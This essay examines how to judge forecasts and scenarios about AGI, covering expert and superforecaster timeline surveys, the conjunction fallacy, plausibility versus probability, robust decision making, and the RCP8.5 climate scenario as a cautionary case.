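AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the two questions and reporting a range, from a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 to an 80% chance by 2103. A range reflects the uncertainty better than a single year, but this one still averages two answers that can't both be right. It is also too wide to help a reviewer much in judging a scenario's dates.

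The researchers have been wrong about their own field too. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that a similar survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published its AI agents' solution to one in September 2026.

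### Forecasters and insiders

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly asks AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters the same kinds of questions. In spring 2026, it asked when an AI would be able to outperform nine in ten professionals at nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

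Those dates are easy to misread, because they assume that such an AI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. The chance by 2050 is then roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

Experts put the 75% point at 2065, which gives about 60% by then. So the panel's even odds fall somewhere around 2057.

The question was also about when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than when it actually exists. The Forecasting Research Institute had confused the two in an earlier report, where it presented answers about what panelists would say as probabilities of the events themselves. It corrected the report after readers objected, and a commenter on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* credits titotal with a full explanation of the error.

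People inside AI companies expect much faster progress than others do. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. Disagreement between experts accounted for about half the variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. The survey in *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) covered 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 US adults (sample sizes from Zhou, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Work*). In it, 91% of the staff but only 39% of the adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

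Staff at AI companies know more about the technology than most people, but they also have more to gain from believing in it. Todd compared different groups' forecasts with the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters, for example, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they had already reached $100 billion in July. AI experts had also underestimated progress, while company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

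This is good evidence that insiders understood the technology's short-term progress. It is weaker evidence about the long term, because a period of fast progress favours whoever was most optimistic. It also doesn't show that insiders understand the rest of society. In the survey by Sacher and colleagues, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong among Anthropic's staff and other workers. The two groups seem to disagree about what AI will be able to do, but much less about how a given level of ability would affect jobs. So an insider is well placed to judge whether a scenario's AI could exist in two years, but has no obvious advantage in judging the scenario's unemployment rate.

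### Splitting a scenario by field

Nobody is an expert on Plan A's world as a whole, but many of its claims belong to existing fields:

| Claim in Plan A | Who could judge it |
|---|---|
| Inspectors can find 98.5% of existing AI chips | Arms inspectors and chip supply specialists |
| American factories can build 80 million robots by 2032 | Manufacturing engineers |
| Permit fees can pay for the citizen's dividend | Public finance economists |
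| Canada would host Chinese data centres | Specialists in Canadian politics and international law |
| The threat to destroy data centres would stop cheating | Scholars of nuclear deterrence |

Specialists such as engineers and economists have seen real cases, but AGI may change the facts behind their experience. An engineer who says a power station takes five years to build is assuming human builders, and an economist may assume that people own the machines. An author should therefore ask reviewers which facts their answers rely on.

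Even if every specialist approves their own part of a scenario, the parts may not fit together. An arms inspector might accept that finding a secret AI project would take two months, and an AI researcher might accept that an intelligence explosion would take one. Together, these timelines would let a cheater finish before inspectors found the project.

Specialists have little reason to check the connections between parts of a scenario, because half of each connection lies outside their field. Authors know all the parts but may not want to find a problem. One solution is to have each specialist list the figures they took from other parts of the scenario. If the economist's list includes 80 million robots and the engineer thinks 40 million is more likely, anyone who compares the two can see the conflict. For connections that can't be reduced to a figure, Tetlock's results suggest choosing a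 reviewer who draws on several fields over a famous specialist in one.

Two specialists can also work together on a join. At the Vancouver workshop where Carlsmith spoke, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes argued from history that technological competition can push states to protect their citizens less. Liam Patell of the research organisation GovAI replied with a model from evolutionary game theory in which citizens' welfare can survive under some conditions, such as when only two states compete. A scenario writer could learn from the two talks that the number of rival states may determine how well people live.

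### Two reviews in practice

British officials wrote their first set of AI scenarios in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. According to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), they chose five uncertain factors and two extremes for each, which gave 32 combinations. After they eliminated the ones they considered implausible or incoherent, 13 remained, and the experts voted for the five most diverse and informative. The experts were therefore mainly judging which scenarios would be useful to policymakers, and a scenario could be chosen without being likely.

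The office rewrote the scenarios for 2026, using expert workshops and peer review. Its most important change in method was to separate how widely people use AI from how many jobs it replaces. The 2023 version had treated these as parts of one factor, but a society could use AI everywhere and still keep most people in work, as happens in a new scenario called "Augmented Growth".

Other connections between parts of the scenarios are still weak. The office acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to wider use, and that shortages of energy or computing power could hold back many of these futures. It also leaves out any response by the UK government so that officials can test their own policies. In "Transformation Economy", AI displaces a large proportion of office workers and the government does nothing. This omission is reasonable for a policy test but would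 be a serious flaw in a forecast.

In the two scenarios with the slowest progress, AIs in 2030 "remain limited at producing novel insights". The office published this in June 2026, and three months later OpenAI published its agents' solution to the Millennium Prize problem. At least in mathematics, the lower limit that the reviewing experts approved for 2030 was too low, because AIs had already passed it in 2026.

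The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) consulted a smaller group about its own scenarios. It chose 20 experts from universities, government and civil society, and excluded anyone who worked directly for the AI industry. They received a first draft in September 2024 and discussed it in November, and some gave further comments until April 2025. CFG asked them whether the scenarios were plausible and what was missing. It also asked specialists extra questions. Biosecurity experts, for example, were asked whether advanced AI could help someone develop biological weapons. CFG's staff then compared the comments, checked them for consistency and decided what to change.

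The experts changed the plot of at least one scenario. CFG had assumed that an arms race between the United States and China would end in open conflict. Reviewers suggested that the two countries might act more cautiously and settle into a long standoff, so CFG wrote both endings.

The group was less independent than the ban on industry suggests. It included Kokotajlo and Lifland, who were writing *AI 2027* at the time, and Tom Davidson, whose work on fast AI progress influenced the same debate. CFG also used *AI 2027*'s estimates of computing power as an upper limit for its own. Any resemblance between its scenarios of rapid progress and *AI 2027* would therefore add little support to either.

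CFG's account of its method also contains a contradiction. It defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year in one place and at least a year in another. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, since only the shorter lead fits CFG's reasons for eliminating scenarios. The experts were reviewing the stories, and a biosecurity specialist would have had no reason to compare the two definitions. A careful reader with no special knowledge could have caught the contradiction.

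### What an expert's name adds

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who helped organise the Vancouver workshop, hoped it would make more people realise that nobody has a plan for life after AGI. In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he worries that it might instead "make it seem like experts are calmly handling the situation".

A list of reviewers can mislead readers. "More than 70 experts contributed" sounds like 70 endorsements, even if most of them answered questions about one factor or voted on which stories to develop. Authors could avoid this by publishing what each reviewer judged and any serious objections they rejected.

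Duvenaud wants experts involved, but he thinks they speculate too little, perhaps because speculation looks amateurish. He wishes he had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. Such guesses give other people something to criticise. They would also have made it clearer to outsiders how undeveloped the field's thinking is, which a vague endorsement from a famous professor hides.

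### AI models as reviewers

AI models have recently become good forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* shows that professional forecasters beat the best bots in each of the four quarters to mid-2025. It also warns that when tests use questions that have already resolved, the answers can leak to the AI. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that in May 2026, AIs were approaching the accuracy of the combined forecast of users of the website Metaculus but were still far behind its professionals. By July, AI agents were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on a test called ForecastBench. De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament in August.

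These results come from questions that resolve soon, so they provide the feedback that post-AGI scenarios lack. An AI that forecasts elections well may be no better than Tetlock's experts at judging the world of 2040. It could still be very useful for checking whether a scenario's claims are consistent with each other. A scenario with 300 claims has 44,850 pairs, more than any human reviewer would compare but manageable for an AI. A person could then check the few dozen conflicts it reported.

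Authors could test an AI reviewer by planting 20 contradictions in a scenario and counting how many it finds and how many false alarms it raises. Human reviewers could take the same test. Some of the contradictions should appear only when three claims are considered together, since comparing claims in pairs would miss those.

People have more often used AI to write such work than to review it. For the RAND report on AGI forecasting, Sarma and colleagues had three companies' models draft most of the text, while people directed, checked and revised it. A model that reviews a scenario it wrote may repeat its own mistakes, as could one model playing five experts. AI reviewers may also have a conflict of interest when parts of a scenario are about how far people should trust AI. For those parts, authors should at least use models from several companies and have people read the passages where the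 models found nothing wrong.

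## How does plausibility differ from probability?

A scenario that satisfies every reviewer may still be very unlikely, partly because the details that make it convincing also make it less probable. *AI 2027*, for example, gives the exact count of a committee's 6–4 vote, which makes the meeting easier to picture but the story less likely.

### Linda and the invasion of Poland

According to the conjunction rule of probability theory, two things together are never more probable than either one alone:

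P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A and B together can't be more probable than A alone, because A happens in every world where both happen. In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published experiments in which most people broke this rule. They described Linda, a 31-year-old who had studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second answer, which can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In a version without the description of her character, almost everybody obeyed the rule. People had apparently judged how well each answer fitted the description of Linda.

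A plausible cause can mislead people in the same way. At a forecasting conference in July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group, mostly professional analysts, how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. The average answer was 0.14%. A second group, asked how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would end, gave 0.47%, more than three times as much. Some of this gap may be reasonable, since an analyst who had not considered an invasion of Poland should raise the estimate on hearing about it. But the analyst should then raise it for both questions.

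Some psychologists object that "probable" can mean something like "plausible" in ordinary speech, so the students may have been answering a different question. People make the mistake much less often when asked how many out of 100 people fit each description. But Tversky and Kahneman found the same mistake in a betting game that never mentioned probability. Players chose a sequence of colours and won if it came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of those playing for real money, 65% preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to red-green-red-red-red, although the longer sequence contains the shorter one. The objection therefore seems to explain only part of the result.

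Counting imagined futures can help readers judge how likely a scenario is. A reader might imagine 100 futures and decide that the United States and China sign a treaty in 20 of them, and that the treaty lasts until 2040 in five of those 20. A story that needs both events then has at most a 5% chance.

### The weakest link

Kahneman and Tversky (1981), in *The Simulation Heuristic*, suggest that people often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can imagine a path to it. A good path has no step that requires a rare event or a strange coincidence. From informal observation, they thought a scenario's plausibility depended much more on its weakest step than on how many steps it had.

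Probability depends on both. If a story has 20 independent steps and each has a 90% chance, the chance of all 20 is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

A reader who looks only for a weak link will not find one, yet the story has just a 12% chance of coming true.

Kahneman and Tversky also expected two biases that they had not yet tested. First, people would underestimate the likelihood of slow, incremental change, because dramatic events make better turning points. If so, readers will find the takeover in *AI 2027* easier to believe than gradual disempowerment, whichever is more likely. Second, people would underestimate the likelihood of outcomes that can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely, such as the failure of a plan. If Plan A's treaty could collapse in 100 independent ways, each with a 2% chance, it would have an 87% chance of collapsing.

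### How much does a low probability prove?

Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, does a similar calculation for economic models that take things like secure property rights for granted. If an analysis needs all ten of its assumptions to be right, and each has a 60% chance of being right, the analysis holds in only 0.6% of worlds.

This figure also depends on the assumptions being independent. Two assumptions that each have a 60% chance of being right have a 36% chance of both being right if they are independent, 60% if they are always right together, and 20% if they conflict as much as possible. Kulveit points out that some models combine conflicting assumptions, which would make those models even less likely to be right.

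The steps of a story often support one another instead. Suppose the 20 steps all depend on how fast AI improves. If it improves quickly, each step has a 99% chance, and if it improves slowly, each has an 81% chance. If fast and slow progress are equally likely, each step still has a 90% chance overall, but the chance of all 20 is now

(0.99²⁰ + 0.81²⁰) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.42

That is more than three times the earlier figure, without any change in the average chance of a single step.

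A story may also be only one of many ways to reach its ending. Take the claim that most American adults will live mainly on government payments by 2045. These probabilities are illustrative:

| How it happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| A treaty with China and a dividend, as in Plan A | 3% |
| A slump like Citrini's, followed by permanent emergency payments | 6% |
| Gradual automation and steadily rising benefits | 14% |
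| Some other way | 12% |
| Total | 35% |

Even if a critic proved the first path impossible, the claim would still have about a 32% chance of being true. So the low probability of Plan A's whole story is weak evidence about whether people will end up living on payments.

In Kulveit's example, by contrast, any one wrong assumption can change the result, though two errors might cancel out. If every wrong assumption reversed a yes-or-no answer, the answer would be right in about half of all worlds, because an even number of errors is about as likely as an odd number. That is no better than a coin toss, so the warning about these models still stands.

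### What scenario scholars mean by "plausible"

"Plausible" comes from a Latin word for deserving applause, and "probable" from one for deserving approval. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, trace the history of both terms and the confusion between them. Derbyshire, in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning*, summarises three disputes that Ramírez and Selin think lie behind the choice of term: whether scenarios should use numbers or words, whether anyone can predict the future, and whether scenario planning is a science or an art. Ramírez and Selin argue that planners don't have to choose between plausibility and probability and would do better to combine them. Plan A already does this to some extent. It argues that each step could happen, and Kokotajlo separately gives something like the plan an 18% chance.

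Urueña López (2019) reports in *Understanding “plausibility”* that scholars still disagree on what plausibility means and how to measure it. Wiek and colleagues propose looking for indications, such as whether something has happened before or elsewhere, or whether somebody has shown that it is possible. Parts of Plan A do well on this test, since American and Russian inspectors have counted each other's missiles and Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from oil since 1982. An economy that grows by 85% a year has no precedent, so that part of the plan depends on calculations like Binder's.

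The philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubts that plausibility is easy to judge even when there is a precedent. His *(Im)Plausibility2* gives the example of a sex offender who has had 15 years of prison and treatment. The man's past may show what he would do if released, or the treatment may have made his past a poor guide. Missile inspections may likewise be a poor precedent for Plan A, because chips may be easier to hide than missiles.

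Scenarios of the future require two judgements, which Nordmann calls "plausibility squared": whether an event would be plausible in the imagined world, and whether that world could plausibly follow from ours. Arresting people before they commit crimes would be plausible in a world where the police can read minds, but that world may never exist. Banks's Culture novels need to pass only the first test, since he doesn't claim that the Culture is our future, while *AI 2027* has to pass both.

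Nordmann thinks foresight methods cannot settle this double judgement. He recommends either treating the imagined world as an alternative to ours and asking whether we want it, or discussing only what extends current trends. Plan A seems to fit the first option because it is a recommendation, but it still depends on China signing a treaty in the real world. Probability has an advantage here because it has a rule for combining the two judgements, while plausibility has no agreed rule for doing so. If the treaty has an 18% chance and a large dividend has a 50% chance given the treaty, the chance of both is 9%.

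### Ranking futures by surprise

In the 1940s and 1950s, the British economist G. L. S. Shackle developed an alternative to probability called potential surprise. People rate an outcome by how surprised they would be if it occurred while they still saw the world as they do now. Zero surprise means the outcome seems perfectly possible, and maximum surprise means it seems impossible.

The main difference appears when somebody thinks of a new outcome. Suppose a forecaster has listed three results of AGI and then reads Lem's story about Golem XIV, the computer that loses interest in human affairs:

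| Result of AGI | Probability before | Probability after | Surprise (0–10), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people become richer | 50% | 45% | 0 |
| A few people own nearly everything | 30% | 27% | 0 |
| AIs take control | 20% | 18% | 3 |
| AIs lose interest in people | – | 10% | 5 |

Probabilities must add up to one, so any probability given to a fourth outcome has to come from the first three. The surprise scores of the first three stay the same, because surprise scores don't need to add up to a fixed total.

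Derbyshire thinks this suits scenarios because nobody can list every possible future in advance. He adds that scenario planners often deal with what Shackle called crucial decisions, which change the situation so much that nobody can face the same choice again. Signing Plan A's treaty would be one, so governments couldn't learn the odds of failure by repeating it, as a gambler can by tossing a coin many times. Shackle's method also focuses on the most striking gain and loss that each choice could plausibly bring, much as scenario planners look for extremes.

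The oil company Shell avoided probabilities in its scenarios of the 1970s because people lost interest in examining any future that was given a low probability, even if it would be very damaging. According to Derbyshire, scenarios of an oil crisis helped Shell cut production capacity in time, which gave it an advantage over its competitors.

These are good reasons not to rely on probability alone, but Derbyshire goes too far in calling it useless for crucial decisions. A forecaster can set aside 20% for "something else" and take the new outcome's 10% from there, leaving the other estimates unchanged. Shackle replied that a forecaster who does this is merely admitting that the list is incomplete. That is true, but forecasters should admit this about any list of AGI's effects. Surprise scores also lose information that people need when they can't prepare for everything. In the table, outcomes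 with chances of 50% and 30% both score zero. Shackle's theory has the weakest-link mistake built in, because it treats a chain of events as only as surprising as its most surprising step. A story made of 20 unsurprising steps therefore counts as unsurprising.

### Is plausibility just familiarity?

Planners often ask for plausible futures instead of probable ones because they hope people will look beyond past experience. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested whether the word "plausible" has this effect. They asked 264 people online for high and low estimates of future Covid-19 deaths in England and house prices in the UK. Some had to give "probable" values, some "plausible" ones and the rest "surprising" ones.

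House prices started from a median of about £264,000, and the average gap between the high and low estimates was roughly £75,000 for "probable", £90,000 for "plausible" and £190,000 for "surprising". For Covid-19 deaths, the difference between "probable" and "plausible" was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Derbyshire and colleagues therefore suggest asking scenario planners for surprising extremes.

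The evidence is stronger for house prices than for deaths. A few enormous estimates probably account for much of the effect of the word "surprising" on estimates of deaths, and in the more complicated version of that task, "plausible" produced a slightly wider range. A wider range also isn't necessarily more accurate. But the results support the objection that people who call something plausible often mean only that it resembles what they know.

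Past mistakes suggest that looking for evidence can help. In October 1903, the New York Times guessed that inventing a working flying machine might take one to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew that December. Using Wiek's indications would have led to a better answer, because birds could fly and Otto Lilienthal had made many glider flights in the 1890s. The human brain is similar evidence that general intelligence is possible, but there is no such evidence for superintelligence, except in narrow tasks such as chess.

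Precedents would have helped much less with the atomic bomb. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. In 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". In the experiments of the time, splitting atoms took far more energy than it released. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of Rutherford's remarks and soon thought of a way round this obstacle, a chain reaction in which each atom that splits causes others to split. The United States used atomic bombs 12 years later.

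Both dismissals are famous because they turned out to be wrong, but experts were right to call plenty of other ideas absurd, such as perpetual motion machines. So we can't use these two cases to estimate how often such dismissals are wrong. Rutherford's was still more useful than the newspaper's because it rested on a specific obstacle that others could try to remove. Timothy B. Lee's doubts about robots are useful in the same way, since engineers can work on a robot hand's sense of touch.

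Wells also got many details wrong. His bombs keep exploding for days, and his atomic war takes place in the 1950s. A critic in 1914 could correctly have said that his whole story had almost no chance of coming true, but would have been wrong to conclude that nobody would ever build an atomic bomb.

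## Can an implausible scenario still be useful for decisions?

Wells's novel *The World Set Free* influenced at least one real decision, and its mistakes made no difference to that decision. Leo Szilard read it the year before he thought of the chain reaction. He assigned his patent on the idea to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, and later explained that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells.

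### Preparing for unlikely events

Military planners prepare for wars without first agreeing on how likely they are, and Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI the same way. They advise planners to choose scenarios that are plausible and consequential and that require preparation, especially where it is lacking. From ordinary defence planning, they cite a crisis over Taiwan and an attack like that of 11 September 2001, which deserve full plans even if they seem unlikely.

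A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a scenario has a 5% chance of happening and would cause a loss of 100, and a precaution would avert 40% of that loss. On average, the precaution saves

0.05 × 0.40 × 100 = 2

Suppose a scenario has a 5% chance of happening, and a precaution would prevent a loss of 40 if it did. The precaution is worth buying at any price up to 2, even though the scenario probably won't happen. If the precaution costs 1, it is worth buying whenever the probability is above 2.5%, so someone who puts the probability at 3% and someone who puts it at 30% can agree to pay for it.

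The same precaution may help in more ordinary situations. If it averts a loss of 10 in a crisis that has a 30% chance of happening, that adds 3 to its expected value, which is more than it is worth in the scenario that inspired it. In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) give the example of Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise in which American policymakers responded to an imaginary smallpox attack. The exercise revealed that hospitals lacked room for a sudden rush of patients and that state and federal governments would clash. Both weaknesses would matter in any large epidemic.

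Sarma and colleagues look for AI policies that are useful whenever AGI arrives. For example, a government that employs people who can evaluate AI systems will benefit whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Other policies depend on the date. Imposing strict safety rules now makes most sense if AGI is near, while waiting to see what happens to jobs makes most sense if it is far off. For policies like these, Sarma and colleagues suggest deciding in advance what evidence should lead governments to reconsider, such as AIs doing more than half of AI research. They don't expect governments to react automatically, since AIs have already passed many milestones without much change in policy.

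### Plans that work in many futures

In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a method for finding such policies, called robust decision making. Analysts using it start with a plan and look for futures in which it fails, whereas analysts usually start with a forecast and look for the best plan. They use a computer model to run the plan through hundreds or thousands of futures with different assumptions, and work out what the failures have in common. Then they change the plan to cope with those conditions and run it again. A water agency in Southern California used this method to learn that its plan was most vulnerable if rainfall declined, less water soaked into the ground and climate change reduced the supply from elsewhere. It could prepare for that combination without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

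Analysts often compare plans by their regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best available plan would have done. These regrets for three AI policies are illustrative:

| Policy | AGI after 2045 | Safe AGI by 2030 | Dangerous AGI by 2030 | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Prepare inspections and emergency powers | 5 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
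| Slow down now | 30 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Preparing isn't the best policy in any of the three futures, so a planner who optimised for the most likely future would never choose it. But its worst result is less bad than any other policy's. It also has the lowest average regret whenever the probability of dangerous AGI by 2030 is between about 17% and 45%, however the remaining probability is divided between the other two futures. Someone who puts the danger at 20% and someone who puts it at 40% could therefore support the same policy.

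However, a strange scenario can mislead anyone who judges policies only by their worst regret. Suppose somebody adds a future in which hackers use the inspection equipment to shut down the country's data centres, and preparing has a regret of 60 there. If the other two policies' worst regrets stay the same, slowing down now becomes the policy with the smallest worst regret. This happens even if the new future is absurd, so analysts still need some standard of plausibility when they choose which futures to include.

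### Why plausibility still matters

Averages don't solve this problem if the imagined loss is large enough. Give a scenario a probability of one in 100,000 and a loss of a million, and the same precaution is worth

0.00001 × 0.40 × 1,000,000 = 4

That is twice its value in the original example. For an event without precedent, nobody can tell a chance of one in 100,000 from one in ten million, so an author can argue for a bigger budget just by imagining a bigger disaster. Sarma and colleagues warn that this reasoning "can justify almost any level of precautionary spending". They add that the downsides of precaution are easy to overlook, because nobody can count the inventions that a bad rule prevented.

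An extreme version is the "one percent doctrine", which treats a threat with a 1% chance of being real as a certainty. If the scenario in the original example had a 1% chance instead of 5%, treating it as certain would raise the precaution's value a hundredfold, from 0.4 to 40. Montgomery and Nelson call the American alarm over Iraq's weapons programmes a tragic example of where this can lead.

Montgomery and Nelson see a need for what the sociologist Lee Clarke calls possibilistic thinking, which concentrates on how bad an event would be instead of how likely it is. Before September 2001, American agencies failed to act on warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, because they considered the plot very unlikely. But vivid scenarios can draw attention away from likelier ones. They cite Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise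 attack on the United States, which was improbable. Preparing for such an attack meant keeping weapons ready to launch at very short notice, which made an accidental war more likely.

Their remedy is to change as little of the present as possible when imagining the future. They would exclude scenarios that need machine learning methods nobody has yet, or that assume a singularity soon. Applied strictly in 2020, when they wrote this, their rule would have excluded much of what AI can do in 2026, including solving a Millennium Prize problem. A filter based on existing technology is too strict for a field that changes this quickly.

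A better filter would be stricter for scenarios that take more resources to act on. President Reagan asked about the security of America's nuclear command systems after watching *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager hacks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. The question was sensible and took little effort to ask, however unlikely the plot was. President Clinton increased spending on biological defence after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel based on implausible biology. The spending may have been justified, but how much to spend depends on which attacks are possible, and the novel was a poor guide to that.

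### A stress test mistaken for a forecast

Climate scientists have argued for years over a scenario called RCP8.5, in which carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) explain in *On the death of RCP8.5* that researchers chose it to represent the high end of the scenarios without climate policy, at around the 90th percentile. This didn't mean it had a 10% chance of happening. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* points out that nobody had designed the underlying scenarios to be equally likely.

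Many people nevertheless presented RCP8.5 as "business as usual", the future to expect without new policies. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who made the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them. *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality* (Pielke and Ritchie, 2021) called the misuse of such scenarios "pervasive and consequential". Other critics doubted that the world had enough recoverable coal for RCP8.5.

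A scenario's label matters because different decisions need different scenarios. An engineer testing whether a flood barrier would survive the worst case can reasonably use an extreme scenario. A government weighing the cost of cutting emissions against the damage avoided needs the average damage across scenarios, weighted by their probability. Suppose climate damage would be 100 in an extreme scenario with a 5% chance and 20 otherwise. The average is 24, so a government that treated the extreme scenario as business as usual would overestimate the damage more than fourfold.

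RCP8.5 also had defenders. Woodwell Climate's *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* describes a 2020 paper by Woodwell researchers Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy. They found that total emissions since 2005 were within 1% of RCP8.5's, and argued that RCP8.5 was also the best match for existing policies until about 2050. The agreement with past emissions is fairly weak evidence, because scenarios that start in the same year need time to diverge. But their argument about 2050 doesn't really conflict with the critics' main complaint, which was about the end of the century.

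Other defenders conceded that such high emissions were unlikely. Center for Progressive Reform's *RCP 8.5 Is Fine, Actually* says the scenario is still important for studying climate impacts, particularly local ones. Strong warming makes a small local effect easier to distinguish from natural variation. In Rutgers' *Why Scientists Retired the Dire Climate Scenario Used for Over a Decade*, the climate scientist Robert Kopp adds that much research examines how the climate behaves under certain conditions, whether or not they are likely. In 2022, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) similarly called high-end scenarios very useful for exploring risks but said that people should not present them as business as usual, in a passage that Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5* quotes.

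In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues introduced the next set of official scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They judged that emissions as high as those in RCP8.5's successor had become implausible, because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent trends. Their new high scenario is meant to be "as high as plausible", meaning that its likelihood is more than negligible. They give no probabilities, since these would depend on judgements that researchers don't share. Hausfather writes in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026) that the new high scenario leads to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.6–4.9°C for the highest scenarios of the previous three generations.

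President Trump claimed that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. *Factcheck* (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026) calls this false. Labeling the extreme scenario RCP8.5 as the expected future had made his claim easier to believe, because people could take the scenario's retirement as a failed prediction. The label can also exaggerate success. Expected warming under current policies is about 1.7°C lower than in RCP8.5, but Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of that difference to real progress. The rest comes from comparing today's policies with a future that was never likely.

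Research based on RCP8.5 still has value. Hausfather estimates that even if current policies continue, warming has a one-in-four chance of exceeding 4°C by 2150, partly because the climate may respond more strongly than expected. Studies of how crops would fare at 4°C are therefore still useful, although estimates of when the world will reach that temperature may need to be revised.

### Is Plan A a fair benchmark?

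Kokotajlo gives something like Plan A only an 18% chance of happening, but he and Alexander defend it as a benchmark for other proposals. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander also argues for publishing it before governments want it. He cites the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens in a crisis, and that whoever has a plausible plan ready then will shape the result. A low chance of adoption today is a weak objection to publishing the plan, because it is meant for a time when politicians are more willing to consider drastic measures.

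Kokotajlo also described four alternatives to the plan to Lawfare. Plan D is to race at full speed, and Plan C is to slow down by a few months while staying ahead of China. Plan B adds measures to hold China back, from stricter export controls to sabotage or even military strikes. Plan S is to shut AI development down. Comparing five plans for the same problem is more useful than asking whether any one of them is likely.

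Plan A's story assumes an unusually wise American government, so a modest proposal designed for an ordinary government will look worse beside it. To compare them fairly, a critic could assume a wise government for every proposal or for none.

A government deciding whether to attempt Plan A would also need a different probability from Kokotajlo's 18%, which includes the chance that nobody tries. It would need the chance of completing the plan once it had begun. Suppose that completing the plan is worth 90, that a treaty which collapses halfway is worth 20, and that a modest alternative is worth 50. If q is the chance of completing the plan, it is the better choice when

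90q + 20(1 − q) > 50

This requires q to be above about 43%. Davidson's objection about dry tinder is a reason to think that a treaty that collapses halfway could be worth much less than 20. If it were worth −50, q would have to be above 71%.

Parts of the plan can be worth doing even if the scenario is implausible. Technology for inspecting data centres would help with almost any international agreement on AI, and governments could develop it without deciding whether to aim for superintelligence in 2040.

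### Do scenarios improve decisions?

Much of the evidence that scenarios help comes from success stories, such as Shell's preparations for an oil crisis. These are hard to learn from because companies that prepared for the wrong future have little reason to publicise it. Experiments provide better evidence, though on much smaller problems.

In a 2017 experiment, Min Gong, Robert Lempert and colleagues gave some people a forecast and others a set of scenarios, then asked them to recommend a policy for managing a fishery. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but those with scenarios more often chose policies that worked across the full range of possible futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. This supports the claim that scenarios lead people to choose robust plans. Whether those plans are better depends on how likely the worst cases are and how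 much people give up for the extra safety.

Scenarios can also correct overconfidence. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that business students tended to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios. But Tetlock found that scenarios can make experts too open to different possibilities. When he had them imagine many detailed ways events might unfold, the probabilities they gave added up to well over 100%. The experts who drew on many ideas, usually his better forecasters, were the most affected.

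Other research suggests that imagining a future can change what people do, whether or not the action is good for them. In a 1982 study by Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter, some residents of Tempe, Arizona, heard about the benefits of cable television, while others imagined themselves enjoying them. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 47% of the second. A vivid AI scenario could have a similar effect on a politician, so if it prompts action, that is poor evidence that the action was wise.

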